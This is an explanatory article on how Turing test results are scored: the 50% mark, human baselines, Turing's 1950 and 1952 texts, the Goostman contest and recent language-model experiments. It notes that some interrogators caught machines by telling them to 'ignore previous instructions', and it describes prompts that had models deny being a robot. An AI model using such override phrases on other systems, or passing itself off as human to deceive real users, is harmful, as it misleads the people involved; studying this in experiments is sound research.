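# Pass marks for the Turing test: the 50% identification benchmark and measures of human-likeness

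## What does it mean to pass a Turing test?

The Turing test is a game in which a person tries to work out, from typed conversation alone, whether a hidden partner is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to deserve discussion. Since then, people have played it for prize money, as an online pastime and in controlled experiments. Every version produces a count of how often the interrogators took the machine for a person. Researchers have set different pass marks for that count, so two experiments with nearly the same numbers can lead to different conclusions about whether the machine passed.

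Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, started from a party game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, questions them, and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't judge by tone of voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, though the man can claim to be telling the truth too. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

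The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the game as most people now understand it, without the guessing about men and women. The interrogator faces one person and one machine, and has to say which is the person. Experimenters call the two hidden players witnesses, and the interrogator's answer is the verdict. The interrogator knows that one of the players is a machine and is trying to catch it, so a chatbot that fools an unsuspecting customer has not passed a Turing test.

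The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the length of the conversation, the number of exchanges and the percentage that counts as success as "adjustable parameters".

### Two ways to play

In a side-by-side test, one interrogator questions two witnesses, a human and a machine, in the same game. Suppose the interrogator, Maria, has a chat window for each witness and asks both what the worst meal they have ever cooked is. The witness on the left describes a lasagne that came out of the oven still frozen in the middle. The witness on the right writes "toast, somehow". After a few more questions, time runs out, and Maria picks the witness on the right as the human. If that witness is the machine, it wins the game and the human loses.

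The experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) follow this pattern closely. Interrogators used a split screen and could send messages of up to 300 characters. In the main studies, they had five minutes. They then named the human, gave their confidence and wrote down a reason. The machines' replies arrived after a short delay, because an instant answer would have given them away. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) kept the same three roles but ran the test in Finnish with no time limit. Each participant also answered someone else's questions while questioning one pair of witnesses.

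In a one-at-a-time test, each game has a single witness, which is either a person or a machine. Tom, for example, asks his witness over chat what they did at the weekend and gets two careful, well-punctuated sentences about gardening. He has no other witness's answers to compare, so he can only judge these against his own idea of how people and chatbots write. He wrongly decides that the witness, a retired teacher, is a machine.

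Interrogators often make Tom's mistake of taking a human for a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators questioned one witness at a time, either a human or one of three programs, for five minutes. They judged the human witnesses to be human only 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that people who expect machines to write well start to suspect other people. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

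The formats also differ in what the interrogator knows beforehand. Maria knows that exactly one of her witnesses is human. Tom does not know the odds, and the rules allow a trusting interrogator to call every witness human. A machine that met only such interrogators would fool all of them, but this would be no achievement, because the human witnesses would do just as well.

### From verdicts to rates

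A single game is weak evidence, because a good interrogator may judge badly or a poor program may get lucky. Experimenters therefore run many games and measure success rates. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) treats Turing's own proposal as a statistical test, decided by a whole jury rather than a single judge.

In a hypothetical set of 100 side-by-side games, interrogators correctly pick out the human in 58 and choose the machine in the other 42. The identification rate, the share of verdicts that are correct, is 58%. The machine's pass rate, the share of verdicts that call it human, is 42%. Jones and Bergen call this the win rate. The two rates always add up to 100% because the interrogator picks one of the two witnesses as the human in each game. An interrogator guessing at random would be right half the time, so an identification rate of 50% is the chance mark.

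One hundred one-at-a-time games need a little more bookkeeping, because some of them have a machine as the witness and some a person. Suppose the split is 60 to 40 and the verdicts fall like this:

| Witness | Verdict "human" | Verdict "machine" | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Human | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The machine's pass rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. The human witnesses' pass rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. This is the human baseline, which measures how often interrogators recognise real people as people under the same conditions. The identification rate is the share of correct verdicts across all the games. The interrogators correctly identified 30 machines and 30 humans, so the rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%.

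The identification rate depends on the proportion of machines to humans. If the experimenter had used 40 machines and 60 humans, and the interrogators had behaved in the same way, they would have been right about 20 machines and 45 humans. The identification rate would have risen to 65%, even though the interrogators were no better at identifying either group. The machine's pass rate and the human baseline would not have changed. For this format, those two measures are more informative than the identification rate, but neither means much without the other.

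### Two choices behind every pass mark

In the simplest sense, a machine passes the Turing test if it does as well as a person would. In *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, Giunti (2025) states the general rule that the machine must be at least as likely as a human witness to be judged human. He calls this an absolute criterion because a machine either reaches the threshold or does not. A relative criterion scores how close the machine comes.

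Giunti's absolute criterion is 50% in a side-by-side test, but in a one-at-a-time test it is whatever the human witnesses score. "Absolute" does not mean a fixed number such as 50%, and "relative" does not mean a comparison with people, though the names suggest otherwise. Much of the argument about who has passed comes from treating two separate choices as one.

One choice is whether to fix the pass mark at 50% before the experiment or to use the human baseline, which can't be known in advance because it depends on who is asking, who is answering and what people currently believe about machines. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 experiment, reports a baseline of 67% in the original study and 71% in a repeat with undergraduates.

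The other choice is what kind of answer to give, a pass or fail on the one hand or a degree on the other. Either kind of standard can go with either kind of answer:

| | Pass or fail | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | In a side-by-side test, the machine passes if interrogators are right in no more than 50% of games | Correct minus incorrect verdicts, divided by all verdicts: 0 is chance, 1 is perfect identification |
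| Measured human baseline | In a one-at-a-time test, the machine passes if interrogators call it human at least as often as they call people human | The machine's pass rate divided by the human baseline: 1 means the machine equals the human witnesses |

The same data from Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish experiment fill both cells of the top row. The experiment tested ChatGPT 5.2, a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of it). Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect, and 3 counted as undecided because the interrogators had marked themselves as uncertain. The identification ratio, the score in the top right-hand cell, is 17 minus 16, divided by 36, or about 0.03. The researchers had decided in advance that the model would pass if this ratio did not differ significantly from 0, and it passed. The result depends on the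 ratio and on a decision about how much deviation from 0 to tolerate, and with only 36 games that decision allowed quite a wide range of ratios to pass.

In the invented one-at-a-time result above, interrogators call the machine human 50% of the time and call people human 75% of the time. The machine passes if the 50% mark is carried over from the side-by-side game, but fails by a wide margin if it has to match the human witnesses. A third rule divides 50 by 75 and reports a score of two thirds, without a pass or a fail. Giunti uses the same two percentages to argue that the 50% mark is wrong for this format. The figures seem to support that argument, because interrogators who call people human so much more often than they call the machine human are still telling the two apart. But all three results follow correctly from their rules, so more data would not make them agree.

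Similar results have occurred in practice. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, by Jones and Bergen, reports a public online test in which the best version of OpenAI's model GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, against 66% for human participants. Its abstract describes the model as falling short of the human baseline. The controlled experiment of 2024 produced similar figures, 54% against 67%, but its abstract called the result the first robust demonstration that a machine had passed an interactive two-player test. When Jones and colleagues published the work in 2025, the same sentence began "On some interpretations", a fair qualification because 54% exceeds the 50% benchmark but not the human baseline. A later model, GPT-4o, exceeded both, scoring 77% against a human baseline of 71%.

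### What a pass is evidence of

Turing proposed the game as a way to investigate whether machines can think. Many who now run it or write about its results interpret it more modestly, as a measure of how human a machine seems. Giunti speaks of a "degree of humanness", and Jones and Bergen of a test of "humanlikeness". Interrogators' behavior supports this reading. In Jones and Bergen's side-by-side games, 61% of conversations included small talk and only 12% included any probing of knowledge or reasoning. Segersven and Henttonen go further and treat the test as a way to find out whether a machine can pass for a member of a particular social world, such as that of Finnish speakers.

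Even on the modest reading, a pass depends on both the machine and the interrogators. The machine's writing may be indistinguishable from a person's, or the interrogators may miss a difference that exists. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities using short written answers to stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, rather than live conversation. A simple statistical model based on features such as typing errors, punctuation and length could tell human answers from those of GPT-5 with about 92% accuracy. People who had to pick the human answer out of a pair did only slightly better than guessing, while GPT-5 did far better as the judge. The answers therefore differed in ways that the human judges mostly missed. The study doesn't establish whether the same holds for a five-minute chat, where an interrogator can follow up a suspicion.

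No choice of pass mark can decide whether passing shows intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature that has a stored reply for every possible turn of every possible conversation and looks up the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether such a creature could physically exist, and some disagreement about whether it would deserve to count as intelligent. But if it did exist, it could match a person reply for reply, so it would meet both the 50% mark and the human baseline. Raising the mark to 90% would not persuade anyone who denies that it thinks.

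## What standard did Turing set?

Turing never wrote down a pass mark. In 1950 he asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man posing as a woman, but he did not say how often they would be wrong with the man. Later in the same paper he gave a figure in a forecast of how well computers would play by about the year 2000. In a 1952 radio broadcast he described a version with a jury, and said only roughly how many jurors the machine would have to fool. Anyone applying Turing's own standard has to choose which of these passages to use.

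### Two error rates

Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when a machine takes the man's part in the party game as when a man and a woman play.

Taken literally, Turing's standard requires two sets of games. In one set, a man tries to pass as a woman, and the experimenter counts the interrogators' mistakes. In the other, a machine plays, and the experimenter counts the mistakes again, using the first count as the baseline.

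The philosopher Jack Copeland takes the question literally. In his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, he calls the man-woman game part of the protocol for scoring the test. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) take from Copeland the rule that the machine passes if interrogators do no better in the machine game than in the man-woman game.

Copeland's rule can be easier or harder to meet than a 50% mark, depending on how well men impersonate women. If interrogators pick out the man in 60 games out of 100, the machine passes if they pick it out in 60 or fewer, so it needs to fool them in only 40. If they pick out the man in only 40 games, the machine has to fool them in at least 60, so they must choose it as the human more often than they choose the real one.

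The rule sets its pass mark using an unusual measured baseline, the score of people who are pretending to be something they are not. In a one-at-a-time test, the human baseline is how often people are correctly judged to be human.

### What is the machine pretending to be?

If a machine takes the man's part and nothing else changes, the machine has to pass as a woman. Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's two tests for intelligence*, argues that Turing's paper contains both this test and the familiar one, and that he wrongly presented them as equivalent. In what she calls the Original Imitation Game Test, a man and a machine each try to pass as a woman, in separate games against a real woman, and the experimenter compares their success rates. In the Standard Turing Test, the machine plays against a man, and the interrogator must tell them apart.

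Sterrett prefers the original version, and she explained why again twenty years later in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* (2020). In the standard test, the man only has to answer as himself, while the machine has to impersonate somebody. The result also depends heavily on whether the interrogator is gullible enough to let the machine through or sharp enough to catch it. In the original version, a sharp interrogator should also catch the man and a gullible one should let both through, so the two can still be compared. The machine can also beat the man even when both play badly, for example by fooling 3% of interrogators when the man fools 1%.

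She thinks that the player must notice which answers would come naturally, suppress them and invent better ones, but that gender is not essential. Her example is the television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and a panel had to find the real one. In one episode the person was a professional sponge diver. A panelist asked an impostor what his most dangerous enemy under water was, and he replied that it was carelessness. When pressed, he offered sharks and barracuda, "but nothing really". Three of the four panelists voted for him.

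The argument about interrogators' skill is reasonable, but it assumes that interrogators who are better at catching men are also better at catching machines, which may not be true. Most people have spent their lives talking to men and women, so an interrogator could be expert at spotting a man pretending to be a woman but have no idea what gives a chatbot away. That interrogator would lower the man's score without affecting the machine's.

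Copeland doubts that Turing wanted the machine to pose as a woman. Later in the 1950 paper a man plays the other witness, which would make little sense if the interrogator were looking for a woman. In a 1951 broadcast Turing spoke of whether a computer could "imitate a brain", and in 1952 he said that the machine must pretend to be a man. The philosopher Colin Allen suggested that by "man" Turing may have meant only a human being of either sex, which Sterrett finds very plausible. She and Copeland disagree less than it seems, because she claims that the paper describes two tests and that one is better, but makes no claim about which one Turing had in mind.

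Copeland's reading has a weakness that Sterrett's avoids. He has the machine imitate a human being but bases the pass mark on how well men imitate women. These are different tasks, and nobody has shown that the difficulty of one is related to the difficulty of the other. If men became better at posing as women, the machine would face a harder test of whether it can pass as a person, for a reason unrelated to machines.

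### Is the man-woman game part of the scoring?

The best evidence for Copeland's reading is Turing's wording. "As often" needs a comparison, and Turing gives one in the same sentence, the man-woman game. He also makes this question part of what replaces "Can machines think?", so it is hard to treat it as a passing remark. If the man-woman game has no role in the scoring, it seems odd that Turing introduced it. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges accepts this and calls the game a "red herring", while Copeland answers that it provides the score against which the machine is judged.

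The evidence against him is that Turing never returns to the comparison. When Turing imagines someone trying the experiment with existing computers, he suggests using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they are right, but he mentions no second set of games with a man and a woman. When he restates his question after explaining how computers work, he asks whether a suitable machine could play its part "satisfactorily" against a man, again with no comparison. In between, he briefly has one computer imitate another machine, with no human witness. Since he changes the players so freely, he may have meant the man and the woman only to explain the rules.

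The wording of the opening question supports Copeland's reading of it, since nothing later in the paper withdraws that wording. The wording is weaker evidence that Turing would have insisted on running both sets of games. He doesn't state or estimate an error rate for the man-woman game, or explain how to measure it, and he might have said more about the rate if he had thought the verdict depended on it.

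Researchers have not agreed on what standard Turing set. Proudfoot (2024), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, finds three ways of scoring the game in use: the 70% figure from Turing's forecast, doing better than chance at convincing the interrogator, and the comparison with the man-woman game. She adds that Turing did not specify how long a game should last or how many games should be played.

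### The jury of 1952

In January 1952 the BBC broadcast *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing replaced the single interrogator of his earlier game with a jury, whose members should not be experts on machines. He also dropped the man and the woman, and had the jury question one hidden witness at a time. The one-at-a-time test descends from this version.

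In the 1952 version, each jury judges "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness really is a man. Proudfoot explains that Turing included the man because he feared that jurors would otherwise answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. An experimenter today would use the games with a man to measure a human baseline, but Turing did not propose to compare the man's score with the machine's.

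Turing required the machine to take in a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Fooling one juror in fifty would not be enough, but readers could take the phrase to mean a third or half. Turing may have seen no need to be exact about a test he did not expect anyone to run soon. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* quotes his estimate that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, no questions barred. The machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man.

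### An experiment with both games

For decades, few experimenters tried Copeland's rule, since most ran only games with a machine. Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible, so they also ran the man-woman game.

They recruited 210 people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand for 84 games, half with a machine and half with a man and a woman. They discarded two games because of problems with the model's server and eight because players had misunderstood their roles, which left 37 games of each kind and 185 participants. The interrogator sat in one room with two laptops, one for each hidden player, and the human players sat in another. Everyone first practised on a dummy chatbot that gave stock replies.

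Interrogators had no time limit. When they felt ready, they used sticky notes to label one laptop "human" and the other "computer", or "man" and "woman" in the other game. Their decision became final when they left the room and closed the door.

The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, one of OpenAI's leading language models at the time. A single prompt instructed it to act as a human student at the university, with a gender-neutral first name and surname. It was to answer formally in no more than two sentences, make frequent grammatical mistakes, and seldom ask a question in return. If asked whether it was a robot, it was to deny it in one sentence.

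In the man-woman game, 16 of the 37 interrogators (43%) identified the man. In the machine game, 36 of 37 (97%) identified the machine. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed by Copeland's rule, and it would also have failed if the mark had been 50%, or even 70%. With so few games, the true identification rate in the machine game could be as low as about 86%, but the true rate in the man-woman game is unlikely to be above 60%.

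The failed result covers only one model with one set of instructions. Language models write very differently when their prompts change, and Giunti, criticising a smaller experiment by another researcher, argues that a single unsuccessful prompt does not show that a model is incapable of passing. That objection applies here too. The prompt described a strange character, a student who writes formally, never runs past two sentences, rarely asks anything back and makes a lot of grammatical mistakes. It also told the model to pause before answering, which a language model can't do by itself, so unless the chat software added a delay, the speed of the replies could have revealed that they came from a machine. Jones and Bergen's more successful persona was a young person who used slang and did not take the game very seriously, and later models with other prompts have done far better in side-by-side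 tests.

The two games also had different kinds of players. Turing had wanted a jury without expertise, so the researchers kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the machine game and psychologists out of the man-woman game. As a result, 42% of players in the machine game studied psychology, while 55% of those in the man-woman game studied computer or data science. Players in the man-woman game were also about five years older on average. These differences could not plausibly explain a gap between 43% and 97%, but they would matter if the results were closer, because Copeland's rule requires two groups of interrogators who differ only in the game they play.

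### Did the extra time matter?

Interrogators who could decide when to stop took much longer than the five minutes most experiments allow. The machine games lasted 14 minutes on average and the man-woman games 24. Only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that telling a man from a woman is the harder task, which fits the error rates. They also conclude that a five-minute limit stops interrogators before they have finished examining the witnesses.

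Temtsin and colleagues also attribute the difference between their result and Jones and Bergen's to the missing time limit, but their own data do not support this. They found no significant relation between how long a game lasted and whether the interrogator was right. In the machine games they could hardly have found one, because only one interrogator was wrong. The two teams also used different prompts, participants and formats (the experiments that Temtsin and colleagues were answering used one-at-a-time tests), and any of these differences could account for the gap.

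An experiment would answer the question if it gave some interrogators five minutes and others as long as they liked with the same machine and prompt. Most of these interrogators may have decided after three minutes and kept talking for the other eleven because they enjoyed the conversation.

### Can 50% replace the man-woman game?

Each man-woman game occupies three people for almost half an hour and provides no information about the machine. Temtsin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the 43% in their man-woman games and the 50% that guessing would give. They therefore suggest that, at least under conditions like theirs, experimenters could drop these games and use 50% as the mark.

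The experiment could have missed a large difference, so failing to find one is weak support for this. The reported standard error implies that the true rate of correct identifications in the man-woman game is between about 28% and 59%, a range that includes 50% but also 35% and 55%. Any result from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 37 (35% to 65%) would not have differed significantly from chance.

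The choice between the 50% mark and Copeland's rule would matter for a machine that played well. Suppose the true man-woman rate is 30%, because men are very good at posing as women, and interrogators identify some future machine 45% of the time. The machine passes at the 50% mark but fails by Copeland's rule, because interrogators do better against it than against the men. If the true man-woman rate is instead 58% and interrogators identify the machine 55% of the time, it passes by Copeland's rule and fails at the 50% mark. The Canterbury results don't rule out either man-woman rate.

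The rate could also differ between groups of players, depending on how well the men know the women they are imitating and what the interrogators have grown up believing about how men and women write. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks about the length of the witness's hair, and the man replies that it is shingled, a fashionable women's cut of the 1920s. Players from another time or place would need different answers.

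There may still be good reasons to use 50%, since it remains the rate expected by chance however men and women perform in another game. But using it for that reason replaces Turing's comparison with a new one. Copeland's rule tests whether the machine is as good an impostor as a man, while the 50% mark tests whether interrogators can tell the machine from a real human at all. Temtsin and colleagues' 37 games do not show that the two tests give the same result.

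### The forecast of 70%

The best-known number in Turing's 1950 paper comes from a statement of his own beliefs. He thought that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing presented this forecast as a conjecture. In the same paragraph he says that conjectures do no harm as long as readers can tell them from proved facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the forecast from the test, because Turing could have been badly wrong about the year 2000 and still have proposed a good test.

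A defender of the 70% mark can point to Turing's next prediction, that by the end of the century general opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Turing may have thought that a machine at the 70% level would be convincing enough to bring about this change, but he doesn't say what would cause it.

The 1952 broadcast makes it even harder to read the forecast as a pass mark. If 70% after five minutes had been the standard, then in 1950 Turing expected machines to pass by about 2000, and two years later he expected them to need until at least 2052. He could have changed his mind, but the simpler explanation is that he was thinking of two levels of performance, doing fairly well in a short game and succeeding against people who could ask whatever they liked.

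### How the forecast became a 30% rule

In a side-by-side test, "no more than 70% right" means the same as "at least 30% wrong", so converting Turing's figure to 30% is accurate. But people later dropped the date and the words "I believe" from his prediction and mistakenly treated the rest as a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges.

The 30% mark is very generous. Interrogators are still right more than twice as often as they are wrong, so they can tell the machine from the person much of the time. Giunti defends the figure as a sign of acceptable play but places it at six tenths of the optimum. Under Copeland's rule, 30% would be the correct mark only if interrogators could pick out the man 70% of the time. In the one attempt to follow that rule closely, they did so 43% of the time.

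The 30% rule is famous mostly because of a single event, and not every contest adopted it. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered $25,000 to a program that could convince half of its jury that it was human.

### Eugene Goostman

On 6 and 7 June 2014, the University of Reading held a competition at the Royal Society in London to mark sixty years since Turing's death. One entrant was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. Ten of its 30 judges (33%) took it for a human, and the organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* still describes the event as the first time a machine passed.

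Even under the 30% rule, the evidence for the announcement was weak. Turing's forecast concerned an average interrogator's chance of being right, which 30 judges can estimate only roughly. A score of ten out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 53%. If two of the ten judges had answered differently, the score would have been 27%, below the threshold. The same program had scored 29% at a larger contest at Bletchley Park in 2012.

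It was not the first to reach 30% either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program called PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991, and the chatbot Cleverbot fooled more than half at a demonstration in 2011. The encyclopedia describes all three trials as too small to show how the programs would do against an average interrogator.

Other critics objected to the character. Copeland argued that judges may have excused mistakes and gaps in knowledge from a boy writing in a foreign language that they would have held against an adult native speaker. This is probably true, but Turing might not have minded. IEEE Spectrum points out that the tricks he allowed in 1952 would include pretending to be a foreigner. The persona did not break a rule, but it limits what the result shows about the program's command of conversation.

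Giunti found a more serious problem in the answers that judges could give. Each judge talked to a human and a machine in parallel, as in Turing's three-player game, but could answer that both were human or that both were machines instead of choosing between them.

Suppose 30 judges all find a machine exactly as believable as the person they are talking to. If they must choose which one is human, they can only guess, and the machine will get about 15 votes. If they may give the same answer for both, the machine scores 100% when trusting judges call both human and 0% when suspicious judges call both machines. The machine has played equally well each time, but when judges may repeat an answer, its score depends on how willing they are to call anyone human. The same is true of a one-at-a-time test, and Giunti classes the event as a test of that kind with two conversations going on at once.

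Turing's 70%, and the 30% that people derived from it, apply to a game in which the judge must choose which of two witnesses is human. If a machine fools 33% of the judges in that game, the other 67% correctly identify the human. At the Royal Society, however, the judges could have recognised 95% of the human witnesses as human, which would have put Goostman far behind them, or only 40%, which would have put it close. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who reported the experiment, did not give this figure, according to Giunti, so we can't tell from their 33% how close the program came to the people it was imitating.

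## Why is 50% the mark when machine and human are questioned side by side?

In a side-by-side test, the interrogator must say whether the human is the witness on the left or the one on the right. An interrogator who mistakes the machine for the human therefore also mistakes the human for the machine, and vice versa. The 50% mark follows from this forced choice, and would do so even if no interrogator ever guessed.

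### The derivation

Giunti models each witness's result as a Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible outcomes, which here are a correct and an incorrect identification. When interrogators question the machine and the human in separate games, the two results are independent. In a side-by-side game, the interrogator identifies either both witnesses correctly or both incorrectly.

Write p for the probability that the interrogator calls the machine human.

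1. The interrogator is wrong about the machine with probability p.
2. Being wrong about the machine and being wrong about the human are the same event, so the interrogator is also wrong about the human with probability p.
3. The interrogator is therefore right about the human with probability 1 − p.
4. The machine does as well as the human if p = 1 − p, which is true only when p is 1/2.

In the first version of his paper, from April 2025, Giunti required the two probabilities to be equal. His later rule requires only that the machine do at least as well as the human, which turns step 4 into p ≥ 1 − p. The mark is still 50%, but it is now a minimum instead of an exact value.

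In 100 games, the counts could come out in any of these ways:

| Games in which interrogators pick the machine | Games in which they pick the human | Human's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 45 | 55 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

Each game that the machine wins instead of the human reduces the human's lead by two wins. A machine that wins 45 out of 100 games is therefore five wins short of the 50% mark but ten wins behind the people it played against.

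The derivation fails if interrogators may give the same answer for both witnesses, as Eugene Goostman's judges could. Shah, Warwick and colleagues (2014), in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, report 60 side-by-side games played under this rule at Bletchley Park in 2012. The judges took the machine for a human in eight games. In four of these they also took the human for a machine, but in the other four they called both witnesses human, so the machine gained a point without the human losing one. Step 2 was therefore false in these games, and 50% had no special meaning. If the judges had been made to choose, the machine's eight successes could have shrunk to as few as four.

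### Guessing and parity

The 50% mark is useful because it is the score of a machine that does as well as a person. An interrogator who tosses a coin would also produce that score, and Jones and Bergen correctly introduce 50% as the rate to expect from random guessing, but a coin-tosser's score contains no information about the machine.

A score of 50% is what people would get in the machine's place. If the experimenter secretly replaced the machine in each game with another person from the same pool as the human witnesses, the replacements would be picked as the human about half the time. This would be true even if the interrogators weren't guessing and nearly always picked the funnier witness. A witty person would win most games, but the funnier witness is equally likely to be in either seat, so the replacements as a group would still win about half over many games.

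*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also treats 50% as the best a machine should be able to do, again because the machine is compared with a human.

Jones and Bergen also describe the requirement as seeming more human than half of the real people the machine is compared with. A machine could reach 50% that way, by being judged human over the dullest half of the witnesses every time and never over the rest, or it could be judged human half the time against each witness. Both machines would get the same score, but the second is better at imitating a lively person.

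In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford argued that the forced choice makes the test absurd. Because one of the two players must be judged a machine, they said, half of all humans would fail, so whatever the test detects can't be a mark of humanity. But they confused losing a game with failing the test. People should win almost every game against a weak chatbot. They will lose half their games against a machine that plays as well as a person, but winning the other half is enough to meet the 50% mark.

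The machine has to convince the interrogator that the human witness is the machine, so seeming human is not enough. In a close game, its success may depend as much on the human witness as on what it writes.

### What a 50% result can hide

A machine scores 50% if interrogators find it as convincing as the human, but it can also get that score for several less interesting reasons. The simplest is that interrogators don't care and click at random. In an earlier paper, Jones and Bergen give the example of a witness that says nothing, which leaves the interrogator with no evidence. That example suits a one-at-a-time test better, because in a side-by-side test the silent machine would be compared with a person who was talking, and most interrogators would presumably pick the person as the human.

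A machine that says very little can be judged human when it is questioned alone. In one of the one-at-a-time games at Bletchley Park, a judge asked about holidays, beaches and historic places, and got replies such as "Yes", "No" and "I don't know", none longer than three words. The judge decided the machine was human.

A judge who asks weak questions may call a machine human even after it gives a revealing answer. In a side-by-side test, another Bletchley judge asked a machine the old riddle "What is black and white and read all over?" It replied that it had no true sense of color and could see only RGB values, the numbers that computers use to represent colors. The judge said that was fine and asked whether it liked jokes. The judge sent the machine more than twice as many messages as they sent the human witness, and called both human.

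The human witness can also play badly. In Jones and Bergen's public online game, some people amused themselves by pretending to be an AI. In a side-by-side test, the machine wins whenever the interrogator takes such a person for the AI. If that happens in 10 out of 100 games, the machine needs to win only 40 of the other 90 to reach 50%, so it can pass while winning 44% of its games against people who are trying. Jones and Bergen once gave this dependence on a third player as a reason to prefer questioning one witness at a time.

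A score of 50% can also arise when some interrogators use a good clue and others use a bad one. Suppose 40 of 100 interrogators type nonsense to see how the witnesses react, and 30 of them are right. The other 60 ask about feelings and the weather, and only 20 of them are right. The total is 50 correct answers out of 100, even though neither group was guessing. Anyone who copied the first group would catch the machine three times in four.

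The figures are invented, but interrogators do differ in this way. In Jones and Bergen's side-by-side games, interrogators who wrote something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were the most accurate. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. In their one-at-a-time experiment of 2024, however, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, so a line of questioning that works in one experiment may work poorly in another. These are correlations, and perhaps people who are already good at the game are more likely to write bizarre messages.

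Whether it matters that good and bad clues cancel out depends on whose ability the test is meant to measure. *Normality and the Turing Test* argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is a mathematical abstraction, made by pooling many people's verdicts and treating their differences as error around a mean. On that view, the clues should cancel, because the test measures how the machine does against people in general. For a bank that wants to train staff to spot chatbots, however, the average hides useful differences between verdicts.

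### These interrogators or any interrogator

A result of 50% supports the claim that these interrogators, on average, did not tell the machine from the human in these conversations, but not that nobody could. Hayes and Ford compared the test to an experiment designed to detect nothing. With such an experiment, someone can always ask what would have happened if the experimenter had looked harder or in a different way.

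Hayes and Ford illustrated the problem with the original man-woman game. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women used a wider range of color words than men, distinguishing crimson from scarlet where a man would say red. An interrogator who knew this would watch for it, so a man would have to learn the distinctions to win. Nobody knows how many other such differences exist, and each new discovery could turn a pass into a fail. Hayes and Ford concluded that the game has no stable endpoint.

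In Jones and Bergen's data, the verdict on Meta's language model LLaMa-3.1-405B changed with the interrogators. They gave the model a minimal prompt with some background information, a statement that it was in a Turing test, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. One group of interrogators was recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and the other was made up of psychology undergraduates in San Diego.

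| Interrogators | Games | Picked the machine | Picked the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants | 70 | 33 (47%) | 37 (53%) |
| Undergraduates | 53 | 14 (26%) | 39 (74%) |

The Prolific participants did not do significantly better than chance, while the undergraduates clearly did. An experimenter who recruited only through Prolific could have reported that people can't tell this machine from a human. The students may have had an advantage because their human witnesses were fellow students, who would know the campus lunch spots and current slang. Jones and Bergen also adjusted the prompts slightly for each group, which may have had some effect. But the students were more accurate with all but one of the questioning strategies, including some unrelated to campus life.

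When a fuller prompt gave the model a personality, the students could no longer reliably pick out the human either. When Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with new Prolific participants and a longer, fixed time of 15 minutes, the interrogators still did no better than chance against LLaMa or GPT-5. These results make it less likely that one particular group of interrogators or a short time limit explains the failures. Jones and Bergen list kinds of interrogator they have not yet tried, such as experts in AI or psychology, people with money at stake, and people who have practised with feedback. Practice may well help, since interrogators in their earlier online game became more accurate the more they played.

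### A machine that interrogators ought to catch

To guard against careless interrogators, experimenters include a weak program as a control. Jones and Bergen use ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators can't tell even ELIZA from a person, something is wrong with the interrogators or the experiment, and a score of 50% for the better machine means nothing. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 could pass only if interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine more often than chance and did not identify GPT-4 as one more often than chance.

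The ELIZA control rules out some mundane explanations for a score near 50%. If everyone had clicked at random, or if the chat window had failed to show the replies, ELIZA would also have scored about 50%. The control also shows that the experiment had enough games to detect a difference as large as the one between ELIZA and a person.

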